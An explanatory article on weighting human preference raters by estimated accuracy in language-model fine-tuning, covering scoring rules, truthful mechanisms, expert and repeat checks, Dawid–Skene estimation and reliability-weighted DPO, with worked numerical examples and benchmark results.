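# Weighting raters by their accuracy in online preference learning

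## How preference data are collected and why raters are weighted

Preference learning trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and report which is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses of the kind raters favoured. Developers rely on it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a summary is clear or a story holds the reader's attention. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learning is *online* when the developer repeats this process in rounds, each time updating the model, putting the new model to use, and asking raters to judge fresh responses.

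The usual way to combine reports is to count every rater equally. Accuracy weighting instead keeps a weight for each rater, checks each report against something the system learns later, and gives more weight in the next round to the raters who came closest. This is meant to identify reliable raters and discourage misreporting. It requires a standard of accuracy, however, and on questions of taste it is far from obvious where one would come from.

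### One round

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a round that has three stages and might take a week. The system first draws a batch of prompts. The current model then writes two responses to each prompt, and every rater sees every pair. For each pair, a rater holds a belief q, the probability that the first response is better, and submits a report r, also from 0 to 1, which need not equal q.

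Few real datasets ask raters for a probability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters chose one of five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". NVIDIA's open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offered six grades of preference and a separate option for "neither response is valid". A developer who wants the probability r must ask for it directly or convert the raters' choices, for instance by reading "slightly better" as 0.65. The conversion then becomes part of how the scheme scores raters.

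In the second stage the system combines the reports into one number per comparison, a weighted average, and trains on the result. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the two common routes. The older one trains a separate *reward model*, which gives each response a score s. The Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, ties scores to preferences:

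probability that people prefer the first response = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, the formula predicts that people prefer the first 69% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

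Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley–Terry formula without a reward model. It replaces each score with β × ln(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. The two models are usually identical when training starts, so both scores are zero and the formula gives 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. With β = 1, the formula then gives 80%, and the DPO loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

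In their standard form, both routes require a winner and a loser. The developer must therefore either round a combined preference of 0.7 up to a win for the first response or enter the pair twice, with weight 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Neither formula includes the rater's identity, so the developer has to use any knowledge about the raters earlier, when averaging their preferences.

In the third stage, after deployment, the system observes a *reference signal* p, which is 1 if the first response proved better and 0 if the second did. In the 2024 paper, p reflects which response customers turn out to prefer when they use the model. The longer version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), instead uses prompts with a factual answer, such as whether a certain road is congested, and takes p from road sensors whose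 data arrive late. The system then adjusts each rater's weight according to the distance between r and p, and the next round begins.

### One comparison with five raters

The system keeps a *weight* w for each rater, and the rater's *share* is that weight divided by the sum of all weights. If one rater has weight 1 and four others have 0.25 each, the weights add up to 2 and the first rater's share is 0.5. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change the average, which depends only on the shares.

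In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first response in a comparison proves better, so p = 1. Rater A is always right, while the other raters lean toward the second response or are undecided.

| Rater | Report r | Share, equal weights | Share, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
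| E | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Combined preference | | 0.48 | 0.675 |

The second response wins narrowly when the raters have equal weights, but the first response, which is better, wins by a fair margin when the weights are unequal. A reward model fitted to only this comparison with the Bradley–Terry formula would score the first response 0.08 points below the second under equal weights and 0.73 points above it under unequal weights.

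*Squared loss* measures the error of a report r as (r − p)². A report of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if p is 1 and 0.49 if p is 0. The same formula applies to the system's combined preference, which here has a loss of 0.27 under equal weights and about 0.11 under unequal ones.

*Regret* is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rater, chosen with hindsight. Suppose every comparison went like the one above, with one comparison per round. Rater A would have no loss, and the equal-weight system would have a regret of about 27 after 100 rounds and about 270 after 1,000. Hao and Duan prove in the 2024 paper that the regret of plain averaging can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. With the unequal shares in the table held fixed, regret would still grow in proportion to T, but more slowly, at about 11 per 100 rounds. To do better, the update rule has to keep raising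 A's share as the evidence comes in.

Designers want *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Regret of 2√T, for example, is 20 after 100 rounds and 200 after 10,000, so the average per round drops from 0.2 to 0.02.

This definition measures regret against the best single rater, but an average can be more accurate than every rater in it. Suppose two raters judge two comparisons, both with p = 1. One reports 1 and then 0.4, and the other reports 0.4 and then 1. Each has a total squared loss of 0.36. Their plain average is 0.7 both times, for a total loss of 0.18, so the regret is negative. A scheme with low regret can therefore still ignore useful information. If it lowers regret by moving all the weight to one rater, as Hao and Duan (2026) intend when they describe discarding inaccurate raters "with vanishing weights", it loses the accuracy gained when raters'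 errors cancel.

### Making honest reports pay

The system never sees a rater's belief, so it has to arrange matters such that revealing the belief is worth the rater's while. Squared loss helps because it is a *proper scoring rule*: its expected value is lowest when the rater reports the true belief. For a rater with belief q, the expected loss of a report r works out as

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

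The rater's report does not affect the second term, and the first term is zero when r = q. A rater who believes 0.6 expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 0.6, 0.28 by reporting 0.8 and 0.40 by reporting 1. The plain distance between r and p is not a proper penalty, because the same rater would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1, and so would do best to exaggerate.

Even if a scheme measures error sensibly, the way it turns errors into weights can reward raters for misreporting their beliefs. In a *truthful mechanism*, raters best achieve the goal the model assigns them by reporting their true beliefs. In both of Hao and Duan's papers, that goal is the rater's expected total weight over all the rounds. The 2026 paper gives an example of a rule that is not truthful, which assigns weight 1 to a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to one that is further off but within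 0.5, and 0 to anything else. A rater who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6, and reports 0.6, is 0.4 away if the outcome is 1 and 0.6 away if it is 0, so the expected weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Reporting 0.8 instead puts the rater within 0.2 whenever the outcome is 1, which doubles the expected weight to 0.6.

### Reasons to weight

Some raters are careless or have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a second dataset, of harmfulness ratings for prompts, two ratings by the same person of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Inattention probably does not fully explain this, because the pattern persisted among raters who passed attention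 checks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters repeated identical comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If each rater has a steady preference and each answer matches it with a fixed probability, that figure implies a probability of 80%. Seventy-five comparisons are too few for a reliable estimate, but a rater who answers the same comparison differently cannot match any fixed standard both times.

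Removing inconsistent raters can also change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority judgment on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because those raters tended to give milder ratings. They leave open whether the filtering improves the reward model.

Other raters misreport on purpose. Under equal weights, a rater can gain influence by exaggerating. If four raters average 0.4 and a fifth believes 0.6, an honest report from the fifth makes the combined preference 0.44, while a report of 1 raises it to 0.52 and changes the winner. Hao and Duan cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to increase their influence on the platform's final forecast, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who lie on screening questions to reach better-paid tasks. These cases come from outside preference labelling, so how often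 raters of language models misreport on purpose is an open question. A proof of truthfulness that assumes raters want a large weight also does not automatically cover raters who want the model to share their tastes.

Some raters also know more than others. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required raters of science and engineering answers to have a relevant degree and raters of code to have software experience. Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to account for such differences in the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying the score gap between two responses by a reliability number for each rater. If the responses score 1.2 and 0.4, a rater with a reliability of 3 picks the better one 92% of the time, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks it 69% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0 picks at random. Liu and colleagues point out that a single number per person is crude, because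 someone can be expert on one kind of prompt and not on another.

Sincere dissenters belong to none of these groups, but their reports look much like those of careless and strategic raters because they often differ greatly from everyone else's. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which a rater may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A rater who keeps choosing the less popular answer for a good reason builds up the same record of disagreement with the majority as one who clicks at random.

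Raters disagree often, which leaves much room for confusion. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test that set aside ties and cases where every preference was slight, and still found opposed preferences in about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons. The researchers read samples of these by hand and attributed most to causes such as length, format and ambiguous prompts. Outright errors in the responses played a part in 14%. These causes are the researchers' interpretation, and they agreed only moderately on the labels, but the findings are hard to explain if disagreement is only noise.

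Published agreement figures can hide this. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.890 for HelpSteer3. Better recruitment accounts for some of the gap. But for HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues also collected three to five ratings per comparison, kept the three that agreed most with one another, and discarded comparisons where even those three were far apart. This filtering is already a weighting scheme, because it gives each rating a weight of one or zero based on its agreement with the others. On any given comparison, a sincere dissenter gets the same zero as a careless rater.

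## Choosing what a rater's accuracy is measured against

Because squared loss rewards an honest forecast of the reference signal p, the developer's choice of p determines what raters try to predict. Raters who want a large weight will predict customers' choices if p records those, and an expert's verdict if p records that. For example, a rater might strongly prefer the first of two poems, say at 0.9, but see only a 30% chance that a customer would choose it. Reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.57, while reporting 0.3 gives 0.21. The rater does best to report 0.3, so the system never receives the rater's own preference.

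A developer has five main candidates for the signal.

| Reference signal | What an accurate rater predicts | Delay | Main cost | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome after deployment | What users will choose | Days or weeks after release | Getting users to compare responses | Products meant to please a known group of users |
| Physical or factual check | A fact about the world | Until the data arrive | Small if sensors or records already exist, otherwise large | Traffic, radio channels, dated forecasts |
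| Gold question | The experts' answer | None, because the answer exists beforehand | Expert time, and new questions as raters learn the old ones | Clear-cut errors and written rules |
| Other raters | What the others will report | Until they have reported | Several raters per comparison | Questions that most raters can answer independently |
| A model | The model's score | Almost none | Computing time | Catching gross errors, if the model learned from other data |

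Agreement with other raters and agreement with a model are easy to measure because neither requires information from outside the system. For the same reason, neither can be used to detect an error that most raters share, and a model trained on the raters' reports will tend to repeat that error.

### From customers' choices to road sensors

In 2024, Hao and Duan took p from customers and assumed that the developer could observe it. They did not say how customers, who normally see one response, would compare two. Chat applications already collect ratings, requests to regenerate a response and follow-up corrections, but each of these concerns a single response. A developer would have to show some customers both responses, or give different responses to different groups and compare the groups. The 2024 simulation does not test this because, although its task is to summarise Reddit posts, the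 computer draws both the raters' preferences and p at random.

The developer also has to decide whether p is one customer's choice or the majority's. Suppose 70% of customers prefer the first response. If p is the choice of one customer picked at random, the best report is 0.7, and even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.21. If p is the majority choice among 101 customers, it will almost certainly be 1, and the best report is close to 1. Raters need to know which definition applies, or two equally good forecasters who assume different ones will get very different scores.

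The finished model's general performance can't replace an outcome on each comparison as the standard for judging a rater's accuracy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers pool each rater's labels with other raters' labels, and often with AI-generated data, before training. If the model then improves or gets worse, nobody can trace the change to one rater.

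The factual questions in Hao and Duan's 2026 paper avoid these problems. For traffic, the signal comes from nearly 40,000 detectors that California's transport department has embedded in roads. For a question about whether a radio channel was idle, the platform can decode acknowledgement packets afterwards or check databases of spectrum use. The platform changes the weights only at the end of each update cycle, so the data can arrive any time before then. The main experiment also uses a real signal, about 500,000 recorded WiFi transmissions that show when each channel was occupied.

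In both papers, one number represents both a rater's preference between two responses and the rater's belief about p. This assumption is much safer when accuracy is measured against sensors rather than customers. It is reasonable for traffic, because someone who thinks the road was probably congested will also think that the response saying so is probably better. It fails for the poems, where the rater had one number for their own taste and another for their forecast of customers' preferences. The proof of truthfulness covers only the forecast.

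For a commercial product, the forecast may be what the developer wants, and a rater with unusual taste can still be good at predicting what customers prefer. The forecast is a poor fit if the developer recruited raters to speak for themselves or for a group that is small among the customers. Factual checks do not solve this problem, because Hao and Duan describe verification by infrastructure as unavailable in generic crowdsourcing tasks. On matters of taste, a developer can therefore score raters on how well they forecast other people's preferences, or score something like care instead of accuracy.

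### When the reference signal is sometimes wrong

Even sensors fail, and Hao and Duan work out what happens when the signal is wrong with some probability ε below one half. A rater with belief q now expects the signal to be 1 in two cases: the first response is better and the signal is right, or the second is better and the signal is wrong. The probability is

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = q(1 − 2ε) + ε

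Under squared loss, the best report for a rater with belief q is q + ε(1 − 2q), which is 0.82 when ε = 0.1 and q = 0.9. This rater expects a measured loss of 0.1476 from reporting 0.82 and 0.1540 from reporting 0.9, so reporting the true belief is slightly worse. The distance between the best report and the belief is ε × |1 − 2q|, or 0.08 here. It ranges from zero for an undecided rater to ε for a certain one. The paper shows that the total weight a rater can gain by adjusting reports this way grows no faster than ε²√T.

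The effect on regret looks worse. One wrong signal changes the squared loss of any report by at most 1, so errors at rate ε shift the average loss by at most ε. The system's loss and the best rater's loss can shift in opposite directions, so the bound on average regret rises by 2ε. Unlike the rest of the bound, this increase does not shrink over more rounds. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.2, which is large given that a system that ignored its raters and always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. Once ε reaches 0.125, the bound no longer guarantees a loss below 0.25.

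The actual damage can be much smaller than the bound. For example, with ε = 0.1, a rater who always reports exactly 0 or 1 and is always right has an average measured loss of 0.10. A rater who leans the right way but is always off by 0.1 has a lower measured loss, 0.09, and one who is always off by 0.2 ties with the perfect rater. The system would trust the wrong person, but if all the weight went to the rater who is off by 0.1, the system's true loss would be only 0.01 per comparison.

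A developer who knows ε could try to undo the distortion by converting each report r to (r − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.82 back into 0.9. This works only if the raters also know ε and have allowed for it. If a rater ignored the noise and honestly reported 0.9, the conversion would turn that report into 1.

The assumption that the signal's errors are independent of the raters' reports is more worrying. Suppose the signal is customers' choices, and customers pick the worse response in 10% of comparisons because it is longer. One rater makes the same mistakes for the same reason, while another always picks the better response. Both report only 0 or 1. The first rater has a measured loss of zero, and the second has a loss of 0.1. If the first rater had made mistakes just as often but independently of the customers, that rater's loss would have been 0.18, which is higher than the second rater's.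 More rounds do not help, because they add evidence in favor of the less accurate rater.

A fault in a road detector has little to do with a driver's opinion of the traffic, so independent errors are plausible in the 2026 setting. They are less plausible among customers, experts and raters, who may all favor the same long, confident answers. The result on noisy verification therefore supports using an imperfect sensor much more strongly than using an imperfect human judge.

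### Gold questions and expert checks

Developers can screen raters before hiring them, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, and check their work afterwards. Liu and colleagues describe the industry's usual check as expert review, where a manager, inspector or senior rater examines a sample of each person's labels. Raters who do poorly may get retraining or new guidelines, or the company may discard their data.

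Gold questions are a cheaper version of expert review. Experts agree on the answers to some comparisons in advance, and the developer mixes these into raters' ordinary work. The method is older than language-model training, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Callison-Burch and Dredze on data from Mechanical Turk. Because every rater can answer the same questions, a company can test 500 raters on 200 comparisons each with only 200 expert answers. It would need 100,000 if experts reviewed a separate sample of each rater's work. However, raters may learn to recognise the questions, and then a good score on them shows little about the rest of their work.

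Liu and colleagues object to expert checks mainly because a preference comparison may have no true label. In their model, a careful rater's label is like a random draw from the population. If 60% of people prefer the first response, a careful rater picks it with probability 0.6, and picking the second is not a mistake. A careless rater picks either response with equal probability. The company wants to know η, the share of comparisons that a rater judges carefully, and a single disagreement with an expert is very weak evidence about it.

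The model also gives the probability that a rater's label matches an expert's:

probability of a match = 1/2 + c × η/2

Here c is the average of 4 × (a − 1/2) × (b − 1/2), where a is the probability that a careful rater picks the first response and b is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.8, c is 0.36, so a rater who is always careful matches the expert 68% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin matches 50% of the time. If both are 0.6, the careful rater matches the expert only 52% of the time. The careful rater's match rate reaches about 90% only on comparisons where nearly everyone agrees, with both probabilities at 0.95.

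Good gold questions are therefore easy ones, and passing them shows that a rater is paying attention, not that they have good judgment. They could still be guessing on every close call. Hard questions are unsuitable even when experts answer them, since *Whose Gold?* found that the two screened experts disagreed on about half of MultiPref's comparisons. A developer who used one of those experts' answers as gold would be scoring many raters on whether they shared that expert's view.

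To see how much checking is needed, Liu and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the errors of any test that tells careful raters from less careful ones. They gave the test an unrealistic advantage by letting it use the population's true preference probabilities, which they estimated with reward models. On three of four preference datasets, the test still needed between 100 and 500 checked comparisons per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check would mean reviewing hundreds of them. They remark that a company able to pay for this could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

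### Checking raters against themselves

The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose is to show each rater some comparisons twice and count how often the two labels match. A careless rater matches half the time. A careful one matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the probability that a careful rater has no stable answer and in effect guesses the second time. Overall,

probability of a match = 1/2 + (1 − δ) × η/2

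This has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of c, so repeats are more informative when 1 − δ is larger than c. The authors expect this to usually be the case for subjective material, because people may disagree widely about a story while each has a stable opinion of it.

With δ at 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use in their numerical examples, a rater who is always careful gives a repeated comparison the same label 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so about 89% of the time. Measured against an expert with c = 0.36, the two raters would score 68% and about 64%. If the company wants the probabilities of failing the first rater and passing the second to total at most about 10%, it would need, by a rough calculation, around 50 repeated comparisons or around 1,900 comparisons with the expert.

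That advantage depends on δ being small, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a repeat rate of 68.0%, which the formula converts to (1 − δ) × η = 0.36. The raters might have had perfectly stable views and guessed on 64% of the comparisons, or they might have been careful throughout and often changed their minds. Repeats cannot distinguish these cases because they measure only the product. In the second case, 1 − δ is 0.36, and repeats are no more informative than the expert in the example.

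A second limitation is that raters can be consistent without reading the responses. In the model, careless raters choose at random, but a real rater could save effort by always choosing the longer response, and would then match their earlier answers every time. Swapping the order of the responses would catch someone who always picks the one on the left, but not this. A developer could add a few gold questions in which the longer response is plainly worse. Every other signal in the table can penalise a sincere rater for unusual preferences on questions of taste, but repeats do not.

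Repeats also don't show which response is better. The system can use them to estimate η and set a rater's weight, but not to obtain the p that the squared-loss schemes need.

### Tying pay to the checks

Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should pay raters if it can observe only the results of such checks. In their model, the company offers a contract and the rater chooses how careful to be, weighing the pay against the effort. The benchmark is the ideal case where the company observes η directly. They compare how quickly two simple contracts approach this benchmark as n, the number of checked comparisons, grows.

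A binary contract pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes a test, such as matching on at least 45 of 50 repeats. A linear contract pays in proportion to the match rate. As the number of checks n grows, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under the binary contract and to 25% under the linear one. A proof in the same paper shows that no contract of any form can improve on the 1/n rate.

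A fixed bonus rewards extra care mainly when the rater's expected score is near the pass mark, because someone well above it will pass anyway. Raters therefore settle a little above the mark, where bad luck can still cost them the whole bonus. In the model, raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. Under linear pay, each additional match is worth the same amount, and the effect of luck on the match rate averages out over many checks.

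More informative checks reduce the shortfall under both contracts. At η = 0.9, a repeat with δ = 0.02 provides about 30 times as much information, by the model's measure, as a check against the expert with c = 0.36. A company using linear pay would therefore need about 30 times as many expert checks as repeats to come equally close to the ideal. If raters did not mind risk, the number of checks would not matter, because a steep enough linear contract would produce the ideal level of care even with a weak signal.

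These results come from proofs and numerical simulations, so they do not show how real raters respond to such pay. To set the amounts, the company must also know a lot about how raters value money and effort. The raters in this model misreport only to save work, whereas Hao and Duan's raters distort their reports to gain influence. Someone who exaggerates every preference in the same direction both times would pass the repeat test and collect the bonus.

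## Estimating reliability from agreement among raters

Repeated comparisons can show that a rater is consistent, but not that the rater is right. A developer with no sensors and few gold questions has to look for evidence of accuracy in the other raters' reports. This is circular, because measuring the raters' accuracy requires the right answers, and working out the right answers requires knowing which raters are accurate. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate both together, and Hao and Duan still describe the Dawid-Skene model as the foundational one for inferring truth from a crowd.

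### The Dawid–Skene model

The model assumes that in every comparison one response is better, but nobody observes which. This is the comparison's correct answer, and π is the proportion of comparisons in which the first response is better. Raters choose one response instead of submitting a probability, and each rater has an *error table* that gives the probability of each choice under each correct answer. The invented table below is for a rater who leans toward whichever response appears first.

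| | Rater chooses the first | Rater chooses the second |
|---|---|---|
| First response is better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second response is better | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A single accuracy figure would not show that this rater's two choices provide different amounts of evidence. When the rater chooses the first response, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. When the rater chooses the second, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6, because the rater rarely chooses the second when the first is better.

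*Expectation–maximization* (EM) estimates the tables and the answers by alternating between two steps. It needs a starting guess, usually that every rater has the same accuracy, somewhat above one half.

The expectation step takes the current tables as correct and computes, for each comparison, the probability γ that the first response is better:

A = π × the product, over the raters, of P(rater's choice | first is better)

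B = (1 − π) × the product, over the raters, of P(rater's choice | second is better)

γ = A / (A + B)

The maximization step then recounts each rater's record, using these probabilities as partial answers. A comparison with γ = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a case in which the first response is better and 0.2 of a case in which the second is. The top left entry of a rater's table becomes

P(chooses first | first is better) = (sum of γ over comparisons where the rater chose the first) / (sum of γ over all the rater's comparisons)

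The other entries follow in the same way, and π becomes the average of γ. The new tables give new values of γ, and the two steps repeat until the values converge. No pass lowers the probability that the model assigns to the raters' choices.

A simpler version gives each rater one accuracy, a, which applies whichever response is better. If π is one half, the expectation step then becomes a weighted vote in which each rater's vote counts for ln(a/(1 − a)):

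ln(γ/(1 − γ)) = the sum of ln(a/(1 − a)) over raters who chose the first response, minus the same sum over raters who chose the second

| Accuracy a | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 |

Suppose a rater with accuracy 0.9 chooses the first response and two raters with accuracy 0.6 choose the second. With log-odds weights, the first response wins by 2.20 to 0.81, and γ is 80%. It would take six raters with accuracy 0.6 to outvote the one with accuracy 0.9. If the developer weighted the votes by accuracy instead, the second response would win by 1.2 to 0.9.

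A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 has no effect, and a rater below 0.5 counts in reverse, so a vote for the first response from someone at 0.4 has the same effect as a vote for the second from someone at 0.6. This makes sense if the rater has confused the two buttons, but much less sense if the rater's taste differs from other people's.

The probability γ also means something different from the combined preference of the earlier sections. If 60 of 100 raters, all with accuracy 0.6, choose the first response, a plain average gives 0.6 and the model gives 0.9997. The model treats the other 40 choices as mistakes, which is right if the question was whether a road was congested. If the question was which of two poems is better, the useful information is the 60–40 split, which the model replaces with near certainty.

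### When agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem surprising that the raters' choices alone can reveal who is accurate. The reason is that accurate raters agree with one another more often. If raters' errors are independent once the correct answer is given, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = 1/2 + (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)/2

Raters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 therefore agree 58% of the time, and two raters at 0.6 agree 52% of the time. A developer can also use agreement rates to narrow down a rater's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Suppose Ann agrees with Ben and with Cal 58% of the time each, while Ben and Cal agree 52% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If Ann's accuracy is a, then (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so a is 0.9 or 0.1.

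Estimating reliability from agreement works only if enough raters judge the same comparisons. If Ann and Ben are the only raters, a 58% agreement rate fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 as well as it fits 0.7 and 0.7. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) faced this problem in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, where two language models sorted 35,278 code comments by the kind of programming task. The models agreed on 23,497 comments, about 67%, which does not show which model was right about the rest. The researchers set the starting error tables from 400 human-labelled comments and added a prior that favours accurate annotators. On another 100 human-labelled comments, the combined labels scored 0.70 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.

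Three raters are enough in principle, but they need to judge many of the same comparisons. After 100 shared comparisons, the standard error of an agreement rate near one half is 5 percentage points, so the developer could not distinguish Ben and Cal's 52% from the 50% expected by chance.

The developer must also assume that raters are, on the whole, better than chance. The agreement rates above fit accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, but they fit 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 equally well if every hidden answer is reversed. Collecting more choices from the same raters can't show which solution is correct.

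EM can therefore stop at different estimates depending on where it starts. A *stationary point* is a set of estimates that another pass leaves unchanged. Both solutions are stationary points, and so is the useless one in which every rater has accuracy 0.5, because γ is then one half for every comparison and the recount gives 0.5 again. Sparse data can create others, and EM guarantees only that no pass makes the fit worse. If every rater starts at 0.7, the first pass is a majority vote, and EM normally ends near the majority's answers.

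The estimates suffer most when the third assumption, that errors are independent given the answer, fails. Suppose three raters always choose the longer response, and so always agree with each other. The longer response is the better one in 70% of comparisons. Dee and Eli judge independently and are each right 90% of the time. Even if the developer starts EM from the true accuracies, three passes over a large dataset move the estimates to 0.98 for the three and 0.68 for Dee and Eli. The estimates end at 1 and 0.66, with EM treating the longer response as the correct answer. This happens because the wrong solution fits the choices much better than the true one does. In this case, gold questions are useful only if the developer takes the accuracies from them directly. If the developer used them only to start EM, their information would disappear within a few passes.

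### Putting rater accuracy into the preference model

A developer can fit the raters' accuracies together with the response scores during training, or use the estimated accuracies to decide the final labels first and then train on them.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, takes the joint route by putting an accuracy a inside the Bradley–Terry formula. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the first response, then

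probability that the rater chooses the first = a × P + (1 − a) × (1 − P)

The developer searches for the scores and accuracies that maximize the probability of all the raters' choices. The rationality parameter k, which multiplies the score gap in the example of section 1, is fitted the same way but describes a different kind of unreliability.

| Score gap | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, a = 0.9 | Rationality, k = 0.5 |
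|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 65% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 98% |

Crowd-BT assumes that a rater who reverses, say, one label in ten does so however obvious the comparison, which fits someone who clicks without looking. A rater with a low rationality parameter has trouble with close comparisons but gets the obvious ones right. Raters' accuracy on easy gold questions would show which model fits them better.

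Like Dawid–Skene, both models have a mirror solution. Reversing the sign of every score and replacing each a by 1 − a, or each k by −k, leaves the predictions unchanged. In the rationality model, doubling every score and halving every k also leaves them unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by requiring the average k to be 1.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that use k to decide which rater to ask. A more reliable rater is not always more informative. Under the formula, one choice provides k² × P × (1 − P) of information about the size of the score gap, with P computed at that rater's k. For a gap of 0.8, a rater with k = 3 provides about three times as much information as a rater with k = 1. For a gap of 3, the rater with k = 3 provides only about a fortieth as much, because when a rater nearly always picks the better response, the choices show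 which response is better but little about how much better it is. The survey also lists models in which k varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background, and discusses whether such models should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference, or each person's own.

### Cleaning the labels before training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first infer the labels. They run Dawid–Skene with three possible answers (first better, second better, tie), so each rater has a three-by-three table. They label each comparison with its most probable answer and drop the ties. A rater's reliability score is the average of the table's three diagonal entries, which are the probabilities that the rater is right when each answer is the correct one. A rater whose choices are unrelated to the correct answer scores one third.

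The scores then set how strongly each comparison affects DPO training. Huang and colleagues ignore the raters who chose a tie, give each remaining rater a share proportional to the reliability score, and compute the entropy of the split, which is 0 if all the weight is on one side and 1 if it is evenly divided. One minus the entropy is the consistency s, and the comparison's DPO loss gets the multiplier

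(tanh(s) + 1) / 2

This multiplier is 0.88 for a unanimous comparison and 0.50 for an evenly divided one, so the most disputed labels still train the model at more than half the strength of the clearest ones. A steeper setting would raise the maximum but could not lower the minimum below 0.50.

The two uses of reliability are also inconsistent. In the earlier example, where a rater at 0.9 disagrees with two at 0.6, the log-odds vote favors the single rater with a probability of 80%. The consistency measure instead uses plain shares, 0.43 against 0.57, which give a multiplier of 0.51. The comparison then trains the model about as weakly as a tied vote would, even though the estimation step gave a fairly clear answer.

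Huang and colleagues used the helpfulness judgments in MultiPref, which come from 227 raters, and 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, first on labels from an unweighted vote and then on their own labels. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges whether a response beats one from an older GPT-4 model. The table shows the win rates in percent for the Llama model trained on MultiPref.

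| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 31.61 | 30.28 | 36.90 |
| DPO, unweighted vote | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| DPO, least confident labels removed | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| DPO, loss multipliers only | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| DPO, estimated labels only | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| DPO, full method | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |

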